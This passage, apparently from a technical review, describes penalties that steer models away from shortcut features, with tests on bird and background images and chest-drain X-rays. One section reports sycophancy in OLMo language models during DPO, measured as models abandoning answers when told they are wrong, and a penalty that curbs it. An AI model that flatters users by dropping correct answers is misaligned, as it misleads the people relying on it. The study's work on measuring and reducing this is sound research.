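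Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the approach to large pre-trained networks. Let z be the activations at some layer, s(z) the output that the rest of the network computes from them, and v a concept direction of length 1. They compared several penalties, including these three:

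- **Gradient:** the squared slope of s along v.
- **Gradient × input:** the same slope multiplied by how far z extends along v, then squared.
- **Shuffle:** the squared change in s when z's component along v is replaced by that of another example. This needs no derivative with respect to z.

The main test used pictures of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In all 2,066 training pictures, the background matched the kind of bird, so the labels did not favour using the bird over the background. The information needed to distinguish them came from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Averaging the difference in activations between the two versions gave v, without any bird labels.

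The test set showed 256 new birds on both backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy was the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels, reached 51.6% with ordinary training. It reached between 93% and 97.7% when all its layers were trainable and the penalties were applied at the last one. A network can satisfy a penalty on one fixed direction by representing the feature along a different one, so Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction v every 100 steps.

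With the pre-trained layers frozen, a direction from a linear classifier gave about 80%, while the average difference gave about 90%. This agrees with what Dreyer and colleagues found.

They then asked whether software could find the shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Ordinary training gave 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%.

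In the automatic version, a language model labelled what each of 120 features inside the image network highlights and rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. Penalties built from the features rated most likely to be misleading matched or exceeded 56.0% in several cases.

Two details weaken this result. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The method also used no drain labels to build its directions, but it built them from X-rays that the researchers had balanced for drains.

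### Sycophancy in language models

The Goodfire study also applied the penalty to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. It used OLMo models at the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. To measure sycophancy, Fel and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question, told the model its answer was wrong, and counted how often it changed its answer.

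Sycophancy rose during DPO, although a language model acting as judge found it in fewer than 1% of the training replies, and more often in rejected replies than in chosen ones. It may have risen because a large model wrote most of the chosen replies and a small one wrote the rejected replies, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. Training on the difference between the two sets of replies may pass on sycophancy even if no single reply shows it.

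This would explain why filtering the data did little to reduce sycophancy. Removing suspicious pairs or lowering their reward helped only about as much as a lower learning rate would, by making the model learn less from DPO overall.

The penalty instead acted on the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen reply. It reduced the margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction computed from the pre-DPO model. With the gradient × input version, the 7-billion-weight model stayed about as sycophantic as before DPO and kept nearly all of the benchmark gains. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights.

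The shuffle penalty did well on the birds but failed here, so the right version of the penalty depends on the task. The test covers only one kind of sycophancy, giving in when challenged on a factual question.

### A zero slope does not mean an unused feature

Suppose a corner patch has brightness s, which is 0 in training images of one class and 1 in those of the other. A hidden unit computes the sigmoid function of 40s − 20, so its output is almost exactly 0 for the first class and 1 for the second. The unit is saturated at both values of s, with a slope of about 0.00000008. A masked gradient penalty is then almost zero, even though the unit responds only to the patch. The slope is large only between these two values, where there are no training images, and it reaches 10 at s = 0.5.

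Ross and colleagues used log-probabilities, which avoid saturation in the softmax at the output but not in hidden units like this one. Searching nearby for a steeper slope helps only if the search goes far enough, because at s = 0.9 the slope is still below 0.00001.

Comparing outputs at two separate values does detect the dependence. Replacing s = 1 with s = 0 changes the unit's output by 1, and the shuffle penalty would detect that change. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses the same idea to explain predictions, by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The result depends on the reference, and the paper leaves open how to choose a good one.

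Every version of the penalty also depends on someone noticing the shortcut and masking it. Heo and colleagues call marking irrelevant regions image by image laborious, though software can do it when the shortcut is easy to recognise, like the coloured patch on skin photographs. When Ghitu and colleagues removed some of the masks, the original penalty quickly lost its effect, while the upper-bound version was barely affected until no masks were left.

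Finally, a gradient map explains a decision only imperfectly. Two nearly identical images can have very different maps, because the gradient changes quickly in a strongly curved network. A single logit's map can also include the irrelevant shared component described in the first section.

Human maps also measure something different from gradients, because a player's clicks mark the parts that make an object recognisable, while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. A dog's face can be essential for recognising the dog even if no small change to it would alter the network's answer.
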